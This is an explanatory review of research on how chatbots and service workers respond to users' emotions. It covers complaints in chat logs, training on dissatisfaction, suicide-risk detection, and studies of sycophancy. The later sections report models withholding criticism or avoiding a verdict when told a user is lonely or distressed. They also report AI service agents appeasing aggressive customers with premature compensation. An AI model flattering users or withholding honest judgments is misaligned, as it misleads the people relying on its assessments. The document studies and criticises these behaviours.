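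In conversation logs, complaints usually seem to follow bad answers. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied two large collections of chats. WildChat contains conversations from people who got free access to OpenAI's GPT models in exchange for sharing their logs, and LMSYS comes from a website where visitors compare models. The researchers looked for *implicit feedback*, which is what users reveal about an answer in their next message without being asked to rate it. A user might praise the answer, rephrase the request, ask for missing information, or point out a mistake with or without correcting it.

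In 109 conversations that the researchers labelled by hand, more than half of users' later messages contained feedback, and very little of it was praise. Refusals made up less than 3% of responses in every group the researchers sampled, and were about as common before complaints as before praise or ordinary messages. So most of the complaints were about answers the model had tried to give.

Swearing seems to follow the same pattern. In November 2026 several news outlets reported that chatbots are less likely to fix a problem when the user swears at them. They cited a report by the analytics company Searchable, based on 8 million messages that US users sent to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude between September 2025 and September 2026. *近三分之一美國用戶罵 AI 機器人 Anthropic 新規遏止惡意行為* (葉, 2026) reports that 52% of the abusive messages came after the chatbot had ignored instructions, given a wrong or invented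 answer, or misunderstood the request, and another 8% came after a refusal or a lecture.

24 Канал's *Величезна кількість людей ображає ШІ* (2026) quotes Searchable staff on what happened next. By the end of the conversation, the chatbot had resolved 31% of complaints that contained swearing and 41% of calm ones. It had left 35% and 24% uncorrected. (葉 instead gives 24% and 35% as the shares resolved, probably by mixing up the two pairs of numbers, but the calm complaints did better in both accounts.)

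Searchable's figures don't show that rudeness makes a chatbot's answers worse, although 24 Канал presents them as proof and NEWStalk 870's *Are you mean to your AI chatbot?* says that performance degrades if users are abusive. Searchable did not assign people at random to swear, and people probably swear more when the chatbot has already failed several times to fix a problem. Such a problem would be hard to fix however politely the user asked. A message made up mostly of insults may also leave out what went wrong. The voice experiments by Luo and colleagues are some evidence against a direct effect of tone, but they used single questions, so they can't show what happens after ten angry messages.

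Searchable advises users to tell the chatbot exactly what went wrong, and to start a new chat if the conversation keeps repeating itself, NEWStalk 870 reports. The assistant can help by looking for the complaint in an insulting message. If a user writes "I SAID no bullet points, you useless thing", the best reply is probably the same text without bullet points. A long apology would take up more of the user's time without fixing anything.

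Models haven't always given a better reply after a complaint. Liu and colleagues used a reward model to compare the reply that drew a complaint with the model's next reply, taking the complaint into account. The second reply won only 58% of the time in LMSYS and 74% in WildChat; 50% would mean no improvement on average. The models in these logs are old (many of the LMSYS replies came from Vicuna-13B, a small open model, and the WildChat replies from 2023 versions of GPT), and current ones are surely better at correcting themselves. But in Searchable's recent figures, even calm complaints led to a resolution less than half the time.

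### Learning from complaints

If complaints identify bad answers, developers could use them to train better models. Liu and colleagues tried this by having GPT-4o-mini write new answers to old requests, then training two smaller models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, to imitate those answers. One version used random requests, another used requests that had led to a complaint, and a third also let GPT-4o-mini read the complaint before writing the new answer. They tested the trained models on MT-Bench, which has 80 short questions written by people, and WildBench, which has longer and more complex requests from real users.

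The results for the WildChat data were as follows, with higher scores being better:

| What the model learned from | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 6.09 | 26.0 | 3.09 | −19.0 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 28.7 | 5.96 | 56.2 |
| New answers to requests that drew complaints | 6.38 | 28.0 | 5.77 | 51.7 |
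| The same, written after reading the complaint | 6.86 | 23.4 | 6.32 | 31.8 |

Of the three training methods, reading the complaint gave the best scores on the short questions but the worst on the complex ones. Most of Mistral's improvement came from imitating a stronger model, since even random requests produced a large gain. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already state clearly what the user wants. A model that has learned to guess at unstated wishes may follow those instructions less closely. If so, a complaint would be most useful when the original request was vague, because the complaint supplies what the request left out.

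Identifying the complaints was probably another problem. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini to find them, and it detected only 36% of the messages that contained feedback in the fully labelled conversations.

Praise was also a questionable signal. Requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than random ones. The researchers read some of them and found users praising a model for not refusing an inappropriate request, or encouraging it while trying to get around its safety rules. In WildChat, though, the praised answers also tended to follow the best-written requests, so some of the praise was probably for good work. A developer who rewarded every praised answer would therefore probably reward good work as well as compliance with inappropriate requests.

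*DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses user dissatisfaction as its main training signal. It cites an estimate that only 1 to 3% of users give explicit feedback such as a thumbs up. But GPT-4 had labelled about 12% of 88,920 WildChat conversations as showing dissatisfaction, and 5% as showing satisfaction. For each reply that left a user dissatisfied, the model being trained writes a new one after seeing the whole conversation, including the complaint, and an instruction to improve. Training then makes the new reply more likely and the failed reply less likely, and the process repeats with the updated model.

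The method does this by reducing a quantity called the loss:

loss = −log σ(β[g(new) − g(failed)])

g(y) is the logarithm of how many times more likely the model is to write reply *y* than a frozen reference copy of itself. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β scales the difference between the two replies' values of g. When the model and the copy are identical, both values are 0 and the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. The loss falls as training raises the probability of the new reply relative to the failed one. The formula doesn't test whether the new reply is better. DRIFT assumes it is, which is reasonable if the complaint was fair and the model interpreted it correctly.

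The researchers tested DRIFT on two versions of Qwen2.5, an open model. The smaller version's WildBench score rose from 48.7 to 51.7 after training on all the complaints. With about 4,000 examples, two rounds of DRIFT raised the score to 51.1, while SPIN, which imitates replies that users liked, lowered it to 37.9. The liked replies came from older ChatGPT models and may have been worse than what Qwen could already write, so this isn't a clean comparison of complaints with praise.

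A fairer comparison is with a third method, IterDPO, which also used preferred replies written in light of the complaint, but contrasted each with another reply from the model instead of the one that had actually failed. It scored 48.9, so using the real failures seems to have helped.

The gains on the other test, AlpacaEval 2, should be read more cautiously. This test measures how often a judge prefers the model's answer to a reference answer. DRIFT raised the smaller model's win rate from 37.7% to 46.6%, but only from 39.7% to 42.7% after a correction for the judge's preference for long answers. Most of the corrected rise came before DRIFT's main training, from a warm-up on 491 examples in which a dissatisfied user had become satisfied after a revision. Those examples contain at least some evidence that the revision worked, which the ordinary DRIFT examples lack.

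The method also can't distinguish failed answers from unwelcome ones. If the novelist responds to an honest verdict with "You obviously didn't get it", the label would probably be "dissatisfied", and training would push the model away from the honest reply. The model would write the replacement after reading her complaint, so it might well soften its verdict. This matters less for missed instructions and factual mistakes, because people seldom object to an answer for being correct. A developer could reduce the risk by training only on complaints that someone can check against the request or the facts, not those that only object to a judgment.

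### Acute distress

The case for acting on an inferred emotion is strongest when a user may be in danger. Suppose the novelist reads the verdict and writes, "Then there's no point to any of it. I'm done." She may mean she is done with the book, but she might be thinking of suicide, and the assistant should ask which she means before it says anything more about the plot.

It can be right to act here on a much smaller probability than usual, because the costs of the two mistakes are so unequal. Let *p* be the probability that the user is in danger, *B* the benefit of responding if she is, and *C* the cost of responding if she isn't. Responding is better on average when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which means when

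*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

Suppose asking a caring question and mentioning a crisis line would do 1,000 times as much good in a real crisis as harm in a false alarm. Then doing so helps on average if the probability of a crisis is above about 0.1%. The threshold for sending the novelist a shorter list of problems was 40%.

This is why a detector can be useful here even if nearly all its flags are wrong. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 involves a person in danger, and a detector catches 90% of these and falsely flags 2% of the rest. Only about 4% of its flags would be right. That is still far above the 0.1% threshold for a gentle response, so the assistant should respond gently to every flag. But it would not justify a drastic step, such as ending the conversation or alerting someone else. If such a step did only ten times as much good in a real crisis as harm in a false alarm, the threshold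 would be about 9%.

A chatbot can respond to suicide risk in stages. A separate classifier, or the assistant itself, checks the whole conversation, not just the last message, for statements about suicide, plans or goodbyes. If there is a possible sign, the assistant gives the details of a crisis line and asks directly what the user means, because the answer is much better evidence than the assistant's first guess. If the answer confirms the danger, the assistant puts the original task aside and concentrates on getting the user to human help. The developer can also pass the conversation to a model it has trained specially for this.

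False alarms do cause harm, partly to people who need help. Someone who only wanted to talk about a miserable week may feel dismissed if the assistant suddenly lists phone numbers, and may say less next time. A novelist who asks for help with a suicidal character could reasonably be annoyed if the assistant stopped working on the scene. The assistant can avoid much of this by asking first, in a sentence that suits the conversation.

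Developers can measure such a system in several ways, and a good score on one measure doesn't guarantee a good score on another. A detector's error rates are the share of crises it misses and the share of ordinary conversations it flags. A compliance rate is how often the assistant's replies follow the developer's guidelines, usually in test conversations. An assistant could follow the guidelines in every test and still miss most real crises if real people express themselves less clearly than the test cases do. Neither measure shows whether users were safer afterwards, which is much harder to find out.

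The assistant can redirect the novelist without softening its assessment of her book. It can stop discussing the manuscript for the night, but if it told her the novel was ready for agents, the rejections would come later, when the assistant might not be there to help.

### What the successful cases share

In the cases where responding to emotion helped, the emotion was evidence of a problem the assistant could address. A beginner's frustration was a sign that they might give up, so the tutor offered support. A complaint about a missed instruction was a sign that the answer had failed, so the right response was to fix it. Possible suicidal intent is a sign of danger, which changes what the assistant should talk about first. The sympathetic computer of 1999 fits this pattern less well, because it changed only how it spoke to people about a problem it had caused. The evidence that they benefited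 is also weaker.

The assistant changed its judgment in only one of these cases, the complaint about a failed answer. It did so because the answer was wrong, and the user's annoyance only prompted it to check.

All of these responses also addressed an emotion that the person already had and had usually expressed. None of the experiments tested an assistant that predicts a bad reaction and softens its answer in advance, so they don't directly support telling the novelist her book is ready because the assistant expects the truth to upset her.

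## How do people in service jobs respond to emotions they see or expect?

People in service jobs regularly deal with other people's feelings and often have to guess how someone will take bad news before giving it. Their behaviour is a useful comparison for AI assistants, partly because language models learn from text that includes many complaints, apologies and replies to angry customers.

The sociologist Arlie Hochschild introduced the term *emotional labour* in *The Managed Heart* (1983). It means managing the feelings one shows, and a customer's feelings, as part of a paid job. She studied flight attendants, who had to be warm even to rude passengers, and bill collectors, who had to make debtors uneasy. Some workers only put on the expected expression, which she called surface acting. Others try to feel the expected emotion (deep acting), for instance by imagining that a rude passenger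 is afraid of flying.

Much of this labour happens during *service recovery*, which is what a business does to put things right after it has failed a customer. Ng, Hong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* that customers judge service recovery by whether the remedy suits the harm, whether the process was reasonable, and how the worker treated them.

Suppose a hotel guest complains that a party next door kept her awake until three. The receptionist can calm her by listening, apologising and explaining what happened. He can also offer her something, such as a free night. She may deserve the free night, but if he offers it because she is shouting, a guest who lost just as much sleep and complained quietly would get less.

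### What anger obtains

*When and Why a Squeakier Wheel Gets More Grease* (Glikson, Rees and colleagues, 2019) tested whether stronger anger gets customers more money. Business students played a bank employee answering a customer who thought his commission was too high. In both versions of the complaint, he wrote that he was "really angry" and wanted compensation. The stronger version added exclamation marks, "How dare you!" and a demand for immediate payment. The commission and the size of his investment were the same in both.

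The researchers expected the response to depend on *power distance*, which is how far someone accepts unequal power as legitimate. They first compared students in Israel, where power distance is low, with students in Singapore, where it is high. They then measured it in individual MBA students at an American university. In the final experiment, American service workers with low power distance read that the firm's customers could not harm them, then handled a complaint about a $30 overdraft fee.

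| Who decided | Average compensation, milder anger | Average compensation, stronger anger |
|---|---|---|
| Students in Israel | $132 | $259 |
| Students in Singapore | $218 | $76 |
| US students, low power distance | $67 | $129 |
| US students, high power distance | $166 | $87 |
| US service workers, told that customers can't harm them | $28 | $21 |

Stronger anger roughly doubled the payment in Israel and cut it by about two-thirds in Singapore. These differences are 0.53 and 0.62 standard deviations, so individual students varied a lot. The first experiment had 157 students, but the paper gives conflicting figures for how many were in each country. This makes the American experiment important, because it found the same pattern among 131 students in a single country.

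The two groups seem to have had different reasons. Students with low power distance paid more when they found the customer threatening, which included thinking he might damage the company's reputation. Those with high power distance paid less when they found him rude. Both explanations held when Glikson and colleagues accounted for how much harm the students thought the customer had suffered. So the first group apparently paid more because they found him threatening, and not just because they took his anger as evidence of a bigger loss.

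The last experiment indirectly supports this, since workers who had nothing to fear paid the angrier customer less. But only 65 people took part, and none handled the same complaint without the reassurance, so the smaller sum or the change of participants could also have affected the result.

Other research describes the effect of anger differently. Glikson and colleagues cite a negotiation study in which mild and moderate anger won more concessions than either no anger or intense anger. *Uncovering the relationship between customer anger and frontline employees* (Luo, Li and Che, 2021) proposes roughly the opposite, a U-shaped effect of anger's intensity on service outcomes. Anger clearly helps with some people in some situations, but there is no general rule that an angrier customer gets more.

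### What sadness obtains

In *How employees respond to customer anger and sadness*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether workers respond differently to angry customers, who usually blame someone, and sad customers, who seem to need help. In the first of two experiments, 144 business students imagined being a hotel receptionist and read a guest's complaint about noise. Each saw a photograph of the guest looking angry, sad or neutral. Students felt more anger towards the angry guest than the sad one (2.71 against 2.06 on a seven-point scale), and more sympathy and concern for the sad guest (4.76 against 4.06).

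The second experiment presented 160 hotel employees with a complaint about a crowded pool and also asked what they would do. Song and colleagues separated *in-role* recovery, the problem-solving and courtesy the job requires, from *extra-role* recovery, which is personal help or emotional care beyond the job. Employees reported almost the same in-role effort for sad and angry guests (6.01 and 5.90 out of 7), but they were more willing to do something extra for the sad guest (4.69 against 4.25).

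That second gap is about a third of a standard deviation, and the guest's emotion explained only around 3% of the variation in extra effort. The employees were describing what they would do for an imaginary guest. With a real guest, a queue or a nearby manager could change what they do.

In a follow-up analysis, male employees reported less required (in-role) effort for the angry guest than for the sad one (5.63 against 6.05), while women's effort varied less. The researchers hadn't predicted this difference and found it by dividing an already modest sample, so it needs a separate test.

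### Is this fair to people who hide their feelings?

The experiment with hotel employees had no calm guest, so it can't show whether sad guests got more than usual or angry guests got less. The student experiment included a calm guest, and students felt less concern for that guest (4.23) than for the sad guest, and about as much as for the angry guest. If people give more help when they feel more concern, as the second experiment suggests, calm customers would get less help than sad customers.

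A reasonable argument for giving the sad customer more is that sadness can be a sign of greater harm. Someone who cries about a cancelled flight may be missing a funeral. A worker who ignored the customer's sadness would sometimes withhold help from the person who needed it most.

But people with the same loss don't all show it. Some come from families or cultures in which complaining loudly is shameful, and some don't think a stranger at a hotel desk should have to hear about it. As the evidence on misreading showed, observers also recognise emotions better in people who resemble them. A business that relies on displays of emotion will therefore give some people less than others with the same need.

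The fairest solution is usually to ask everyone how the failure affected them. A receptionist who asks both guests whether the lost sleep caused any problems may learn that the quiet one slept through a job interview. He should then offer her more because of the interview. This still gives some advantage to people who are good at describing their problems, but much less than responding only to visible distress would.

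Glikson and colleagues warn that paying customers more when they show stronger anger may encourage them to express more of it. They also warn that employees who do this may overlook customers with milder complaints. If the refund budget is limited, larger refunds for the angriest customers leave less for everyone else.

An AI assistant faces this problem when it makes judgments that other people rely on. If two students submit equally weak essays and the assistant grades the visibly anxious student higher, the grade misleads the teacher and is unfair to the other student. The problem doesn't arise with the assistant's effort, since a patient explanation for one anxious student takes nothing from another.

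### Customers and chatbots

Businesses often give their chatbots a name, a face and a cheerful manner. In *Blame the Bot*, Crolic, Thomaz and colleagues (2022) found that this can go badly with angry customers. In one experiment, 197 people imagined that a new camera had arrived broken just before a trip. Some also read about long waits and unhelpful staff, to make them angry. Everyone then dealt with either "the Automated Customer Service Center" or "Jamie", who had a face and spoke in the first person but gave the same kind of help.

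Angry customers gave Jamie 2.09 stars out of 5 and the plain system 2.58. Customers in the neutral story rated Jamie slightly higher, though that difference could easily be due to chance. In a companion experiment with sadness in place of anger, customers gave Jamie 2.53 stars and the plain system 1.90. A human-like manner can therefore help with one unpleasant emotion and hurt with another, and a system that detected only "negative sentiment" couldn't distinguish angry customers from sad ones.

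The reason seems to be that a human-like bot raises expectations. In another experiment, people expected Jamie, the human-like bot, to do more for them than the plain system, but afterwards rated the two as about equally effective. They were therefore more disappointed with Jamie, and angry customers were less willing to buy from the company. The evidence for this explanation is mixed, because the test of whether the process differed between angry and neutral customers was not statistically significant.

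A further experiment varied whether the bot solved the problem. When the bot left the outcome unclear, angry customers rated the company lower if the bot was human-like (4.28 out of 7) than if it was not (5.06). When it clearly solved the problem, its appearance made no detectable difference. The overall test for this pattern narrowly missed statistical significance, but it makes sense that customers would have less reason to resent a human-like bot once their problem is solved.

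Crolic and colleagues also analysed 461,689 chats between a telephone company's customers and its chatbot. Among customers who used angry words, those who called the bot by name tended to be less satisfied. However, only 7.5% of the chats had a rating, and using the bot's name is a rough measure of treating it as human, because a name can follow either "thank you" or "listen to me". The experiments are better evidence of cause and effect.

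Cheerfulness has mixed results too. In *Bots with Feelings*, Han, Yin and Zhang (2022) compared positive emotion from human workers and from chatbots. In the first study, 155 people sought help with a missing item, according to Georgia Tech's *Cheerful Chatbots Don’t Necessarily Improve Customer Service* (2022). Words like "delighted" improved their view of the service when they believed a human was writing, but had no effect when they believed a bot was.

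In a second study, of 88 people, customers who wanted a friendly relationship appreciated the cheerful bot, while those who wanted a simple transaction had a worse experience with it. A third study, of 177 undergraduates, suggested that a bot's emotion can put people off because they don't expect machines to have any. Wu and Li report in *AI-chatbots’ positive emotional expression may backfire* that moderate positive emotion works best, and that satisfaction falls when a bot shows more.

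All these studies varied how the bot expressed itself. Responding to the customer's emotion is a different ability and may be more useful. *Exploring Emotion-Sensitive LLM-Based Conversational AI* (Brun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared chatbots with and without this ability. The 30 participants considered the emotion-sensitive chatbot more competent and trustworthy, although it was no better at resolving their problems. The sample is small, but if the result holds up, a company could raise customers' trust without giving them better help.

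### When a worker takes over from the AI

The largest field evidence comes from Taobao, Alibaba's Chinese shopping site. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment there in August 2024 with 647 customer service workers and 680,676 chats. Alibaba gave 302 of the workers, chosen at random, an AI agent that could handle simple requests by itself. These workers supervised the agent and took over when they saw a problem or an algorithm raised an alert. The researchers compared these chats with similar ones that other workers had handled from the start.

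When the algorithm alerted a worker to a technical problem, customers were about as satisfied as those served by a human throughout. When it alerted the worker to a frustrated customer, ratings were 0.93 points lower on a five-point scale, chats took 41% longer, and the share of customers who came back with the same issue within a week rose by 6 percentage points.

After taking over these chats, workers replied more slowly, sent fewer messages, asked for less information and offered fewer solutions than in other takeovers, though their messages were about as empathetic. Wang and colleagues suggest that the workers saw little chance of saving the conversation and stopped trying. The alerts for frustration usually came only after the customer had been through a long and useless exchange.

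Workers who took over on their own initiative usually did so earlier. Ratings in those chats were still 0.52 points lower than in chats handled by a human throughout, but the drop was smaller than after the frustration alerts. When workers take over early, the problem may still seem solvable.

Pay may have contributed. Alibaba paid workers per chat and multiplied that pay by a quality bonus only for the types of chats that the AI couldn't handle. A worker who spent ten extra minutes repairing a failed AI chat earned nothing more for it. The same rule applied to technical problems, though, so pay alone can't explain why frustrated customers got less effort.

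Some of the fall in ratings may also come from the way the algorithm selected chats. Alibaba assigned the AI to workers at random, but the algorithm picked out customers who were already unhappy, and many of the comparison chats probably involved calmer ones. The drop in the workers' effort doesn't depend on that comparison, because the researchers measured it against other takeovers.

Customers also disliked some chats that went well. In the chats that the AI finished alone, ratings were 0.86 points lower than with a human, yet customers were no more likely to return with the same issue. Wang and colleagues attribute the lower ratings to the AI's style of communication. (Whether satisfaction tracks good outcomes is a question for a later section.)

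### Guessing what a parent wants

In these studies, the customer had already shown an emotion. Doctors often act on a guess about what would please someone, and prescribing antibiotics is the best-studied example. Antibiotics don't work against viruses, and unnecessary use helps bacteria become resistant, but a doctor may still prescribe them, expecting a worried parent to be unhappy otherwise.

*The Relationship Between Perceived Parental Expectations and Pediatrician Antimicrobial Prescribing Behavior* (Mangione-Smith, McGlynn and colleagues, 1999) asked 306 parents before a visit what they expected, and asked the 10 doctors what they thought the parents wanted. For illnesses that were probably viral, doctors prescribed antibiotics 62% of the time when they thought the parent wanted them, and 7% of the time when they didn't. The parents' actual expectations had no detectable effect on prescribing.

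The doctors also diagnosed a bacterial infection more often when they thought the parent wanted antibiotics (70% of cases, compared with 31% when they didn't). If the belief caused this difference, it changed their diagnoses as well as their treatment. They may not have noticed, since a doctor who leans towards a bacterial diagnosis can prescribe antibiotics without feeling guilty.

The causation could also run the other way. The doctors reported their beliefs after the visit, so some may have prescribed first and then remembered the parent as keen on a prescription. With only 10 doctors, the habits of a few could strongly influence the result.

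Parents who didn't get the antibiotics they expected were no less satisfied than the others. They were less satisfied when the doctor didn't communicate as they had hoped. So doctors in these practices who prescribed to keep parents happy were probably wrong about what would displease them, and about what many of them wanted.

Doctors' wrong guesses about whether parents want antibiotics seem to come partly from how parents talk. *Why do physicians think parents expect antibiotics?* reports that when a parent suggested a particular diagnosis, such as an ear infection, the odds that the doctor perceived a wish for antibiotics increased about fivefold. When a parent questioned a viral diagnosis, the odds nearly tripled. But neither behaviour was reliably related to whether parents said they expected antibiotics. Many may only have wanted the doctor to take the illness seriously or explain why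 it wasn't something worse.

Later research supports only part of the 1999 result. *Why do paediatricians prescribe antibiotics?*, an Italian study, interviewed 359 parents, of whom 17% expected an antibiotic. In 24% of cases the doctor wrongly believed the parent wanted one, and in 10.5% the doctor missed a real expectation. If both figures are shares of all visits, only about 22% of the parents who doctors thought expected antibiotics actually did. As with the frustration detectors, most positive guesses were wrong because the state being guessed was uncommon.

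Unlike the American study, the Italian one found that parents' real views also mattered. If a parent thought the child needed an antibiotic, the odds of a prescription were almost ten times higher, even after accounting for the doctor's belief. Odds ten times higher would raise a 25% chance of a prescription to about 77%. The margin of error is wide (from three to 31 times), but this is still strong evidence against the idea that only the doctor's guess matters.

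*Parents’ expectations for the management of pediatric diarrhea in the clinical setting* describes interviews with 36 parents and 18 doctors at three hospitals in Bangladesh. Most of the parents didn't expect antibiotics for their child's diarrhoea, but some doctors assumed that all parents did. *Why Do Physicians Prescribe Antibiotics?*, a review of European research, describes several studies in which doctors said that patients' displeasure didn't influence them. Some Romanian and Italian doctors, however, said they felt pressure because patients could easily switch to another doctor.

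Doctors can also keep parents satisfied without prescribing antibiotics. Mangione-Smith, McGlynn and colleagues (2001) recorded visits to find out how in *Parent Expectations for Antibiotics, Physician-Parent Communication, and Satisfaction*. According to a summary by the doctors' organisation AAFP, they advise doctors to offer a contingency plan, in which the doctor will consider antibiotics if the child doesn't get better. The plan doesn't change the diagnosis, but it addresses the parent's reasonable worry that the doctor might be wrong and the parent would have no recourse.

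The doctor's wording also matters. Miller, in *Tips from Other Journals*, describes a later study in which parents were 24% more likely to question the treatment if the doctor specifically ruled out antibiotics. The researchers recommended that doctors talk about what will help the child. This is good advice if the parent hasn't mentioned antibiotics, but a parent who asks about them should get a direct answer.

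### Expecting honesty to hurt

The doctors' mistake may be part of a more general one. In *You Can Handle the Truth*, Levine and Cohen (2018) randomly assigned people to be honest, to be kind, or just to be conscious of how they communicated, in every conversation for three days. Being honest was more enjoyable, created more social connection and did less harm to relationships than other people had predicted.

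Honesty can still hurt. The people in the field experiments reported on their own conversations, so the results are better evidence about the speakers than about those who heard the truth. The speakers also chose their words and timing, and probably knew most of the listeners well. An assistant that has known the novelist for ten minutes can't count on the same goodwill. Still, if people overestimate the damage from honesty even with friends and family, an assistant trained on their writing could learn to overestimate it too.

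Compassion can make it harder to give honest feedback. In *Lying Because We Care*, Lupoli, Jampol and Oveis (2017) had people evaluate a badly written essay and give feedback to its writer. People inflated their feedback more if the researchers had led them to feel compassion for the writer, or if they were more compassionate by nature. This was partly because they cared more about preventing emotional harm. The novelist's situation is very similar, except that she is about to act on the feedback.

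The hurt from honest feedback is immediate and easy to imagine, but reviewers usually don't see the harm false praise does. Levine and Cohen's results suggest that people may also overestimate the hurt. A compassionate reviewer can therefore give bad advice while sincerely trying to help.

### What could carry over to a language model?

A model doesn't need human feelings to pick up human habits. If the workers in its training text usually meet anger with an apology and a refund, the model can learn to continue an angry conversation in the same way. Developers also train models on people's ratings, and raters may share the same habits. (How ratings affect a model is the subject of a later section.)

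Ng and colleagues found behaviour of this kind in a test with 2,500 simulated complaints. Each simulated customer began with a partial account and revealed more as the conversation went on. Most of the AI agents offered compensation before the customer had revealed much. Qwen3-32B made its first offer in its opening reply in 92% of cases, when the customer had given about 19% of the story. DeepSeek-V4-Pro made its first offer in its opening reply in 31% of cases and in its second reply in another 48%.

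Very aggressive customers could push the agents into accommodating them too much, and the agents often failed to take the initiative with passive customers. Most of the models offered more for serious failures than for minor ones, but they didn't ask enough questions before making an offer.

None of these agents had a job to lose, so this kind of appeasement doesn't require fear of the customer. The test doesn't show where the habit came from. It could come from the original training text, ratings, or a general tendency to finish a task quickly. The customers were also simulated, and another language model scored the conversations. No human workers took the same test, so it's unclear whether people would have done better.

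This habit seems possible to change. Ng and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on well-handled complaints and then on pairs of better and worse replies. The average compensation it gave fell by almost half, while its score for fair treatment rose from 2.95 to 3.58 out of 5. The share of customers who gave up on the conversation fell from 21% to 4%, which suggests the model was also calming people better. For larger models, written procedures helped even without training. They raised GPT-5's fair treatment score from 3.45 to 3.92 while barely changing how much compensation it gave.

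Other human causes have no obvious equivalent in a model. A worker at the end of a shift may have no patience left for another angry customer, but a model doesn't get tired from one customer to the next. It earns no wages, so it gains nothing by rushing through a difficult chat to start another. But if its training text contained enough short, discouraged replies from workers who had those reasons, it could still imitate them.

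Researchers could test whether a model has learned to respond to anger as frightened workers do. They could give it Glikson and colleagues' two complaints, with and without the statement that customers can't harm it. If the model offered more compensation for stronger anger whether or not it saw the statement, it would probably be responding to the angry wording itself. If the statement reversed the pattern, as it seems to have done in people, the model might have learned how workers behave when they are frightened and when they stop being frightened, though this wouldn't show that the model felt any fear.

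The Romanian and Italian doctors worried that their patients would go elsewhere. Commercial pressure can also affect a model indirectly, because the company that develops it has customers to lose and decides what to reward in training.

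## Does knowing how a user feels change a model's judgment?

Knowing how a user feels often changes a model's judgment of something the user has done or believes. A model that knows a user is lonely or distressed is more likely to withhold criticism it would make of a stranger. A user's emotions usually have little effect on the model's answers to questions with a right answer, unless developers have trained the model to sound warm.

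### The same post from a stranger and from the user

Li and colleagues compared verdicts on strangers with verdicts on users, using 200 posts from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, and 400 from r/TrueUnpopularOpinion, where people share views they expect others to dislike. The seven models were GPT-5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B.

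The researchers first gave each model a post and asked it to judge "the narrator's actions", or an anonymous person's opinion. They asked in five wordings and took the majority verdict. Then they sent the same post as if the user had written it, with no other instructions, and recorded one reply. Finally, they repeated that step after telling the model that the user had recently been feeling angry, sad, lonely, distressed, joyful, content or optimistic. Another model, GPT-4.1, labelled the verdict in each reply, and its labels agreed well with those of three human experts on a sample of 140.

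In one post, a juror recognised the defendant as a jerk from college, kept quiet about it, and pushed the other jurors during deliberations. When the researchers asked about "the narrator", the model called this highly unethical and potentially illegal. When the user told the same story, the model suggested that disclosing the connection might have been beneficial. When the prompt also included the user's recent sadness, the model said the experience must have been surprising and remarked that the user had kept their cool.

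Even when no emotion was mentioned, the models withheld from the user between 27.7% (Claude) and 46.3% (Llama) of the criticism they had made of the stranger. The opposite change was rare. Llama criticised the user in 1 of the 25 posts where it had cleared the stranger, and GPT-5 did so in 2 of 57.

Chance explains only a little of this. A model's verdict can depend on the wording of the question, but the five wordings usually produced the same verdict. On average, only 3% of Claude's verdicts on strangers and 6% of Llama's differed from that model's majority verdict.

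A bigger problem is that the researchers explicitly asked for an assessment of the stranger, but the user's message contained only the post. A model may have left out a verdict partly because the user hadn't clearly requested one. The novelist did ask whether her book was ready, so she might get a more direct answer than these users did. The comparison between emotions doesn't have this problem, because the user sends the same post each time.

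### Adding an emotion

On r/AmItheAsshole posts, information about the user's emotions made the models withhold criticism more often. The average rise was 12.9 percentage points for loneliness, 10.3 for distress and 7.8 for joy. Gemini changed the most, by 17 to 25 points depending on the emotion, and Llama and Claude changed the least.

Li and colleagues conclude that emotions act as signals of vulnerability. That may be true of loneliness, but joy doesn't suggest vulnerability, and its effect was about 60% as large. The baseline gave the model no information about the user, so part of these effects may come from having any personal detail. A fairer baseline would include a neutral fact, such as that the user recently moved house. Without one, the 5-point difference between loneliness and joy is the clearest sign that the particular emotion matters.

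These figures come from tests in which the emotion was in the system prompt, the background instructions that a user doesn't normally see. A memory feature might supply it similarly. The researchers also tried putting the emotion in an earlier message from the user, such as "I've been feeling sad lately." The overall pattern was similar, but Claude was much more sensitive to the emotion, which testing only the system prompt would have missed. When the user mentioned being distressed, Claude withheld criticism 16 points more often than when no emotion was mentioned.

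### Replies without a verdict

The models reacted differently to unpopular opinions. When a stranger held the opinion, the models partly agreed about two-thirds of the time and disagreed outright 14% of the time. They almost never switched from disagreeing with a stranger to agreeing with the user. When the user was unhappy, the models tended to take no position.

GPT-4o did this the most. It switched from disagreeing to taking no position 63 percentage points more often when told that the user was angry, and 58 points more often when told that the user was distressed. These figures are imprecise because it had disagreed with only about 38 opinions initially. Gemini also backed away from its views more often under nearly every emotion, by 22 to 45 points, while Claude hardly changed.

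Negative emotions generally made full agreement less common, because models that had partly agreed with a stranger now took no position. This evasive sycophancy deprives the user of honest feedback. A test that counted only agreement would make models look less sycophantic when a user is unhappy.

The models avoided giving a verdict in several ways. When a user accused political groups of hypocrisy and cited hostile comments online, a model might reply that online discussions can become heated. Gemini often rephrased the user's opinion and added that the issue was complex. DeepSeek turned to the user's feelings, and GPT-5 sometimes asked an open-ended question. These questions often replaced an answer, although a question can be the right response if the model doesn't know what the user wants.

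Every model also used more empathetic language under every emotion, and most hedged more. The replies that took no position were the most emotional. But replies that disagreed were also fairly empathetic, so the models could combine sympathy with criticism. If the novelist gets a very sympathetic reply, she should check whether it contains an answer.

### Warm models and factual questions

Factual questions make it easier to tell whether a model has become less accurate. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether a warmer style leads to more mistakes. They collected 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and told GPT-4o to rewrite each one more warmly while keeping the content the same. They then trained five models to write this way: two sizes of Llama, Mistral Small, Qwen 32B and GPT-4o.

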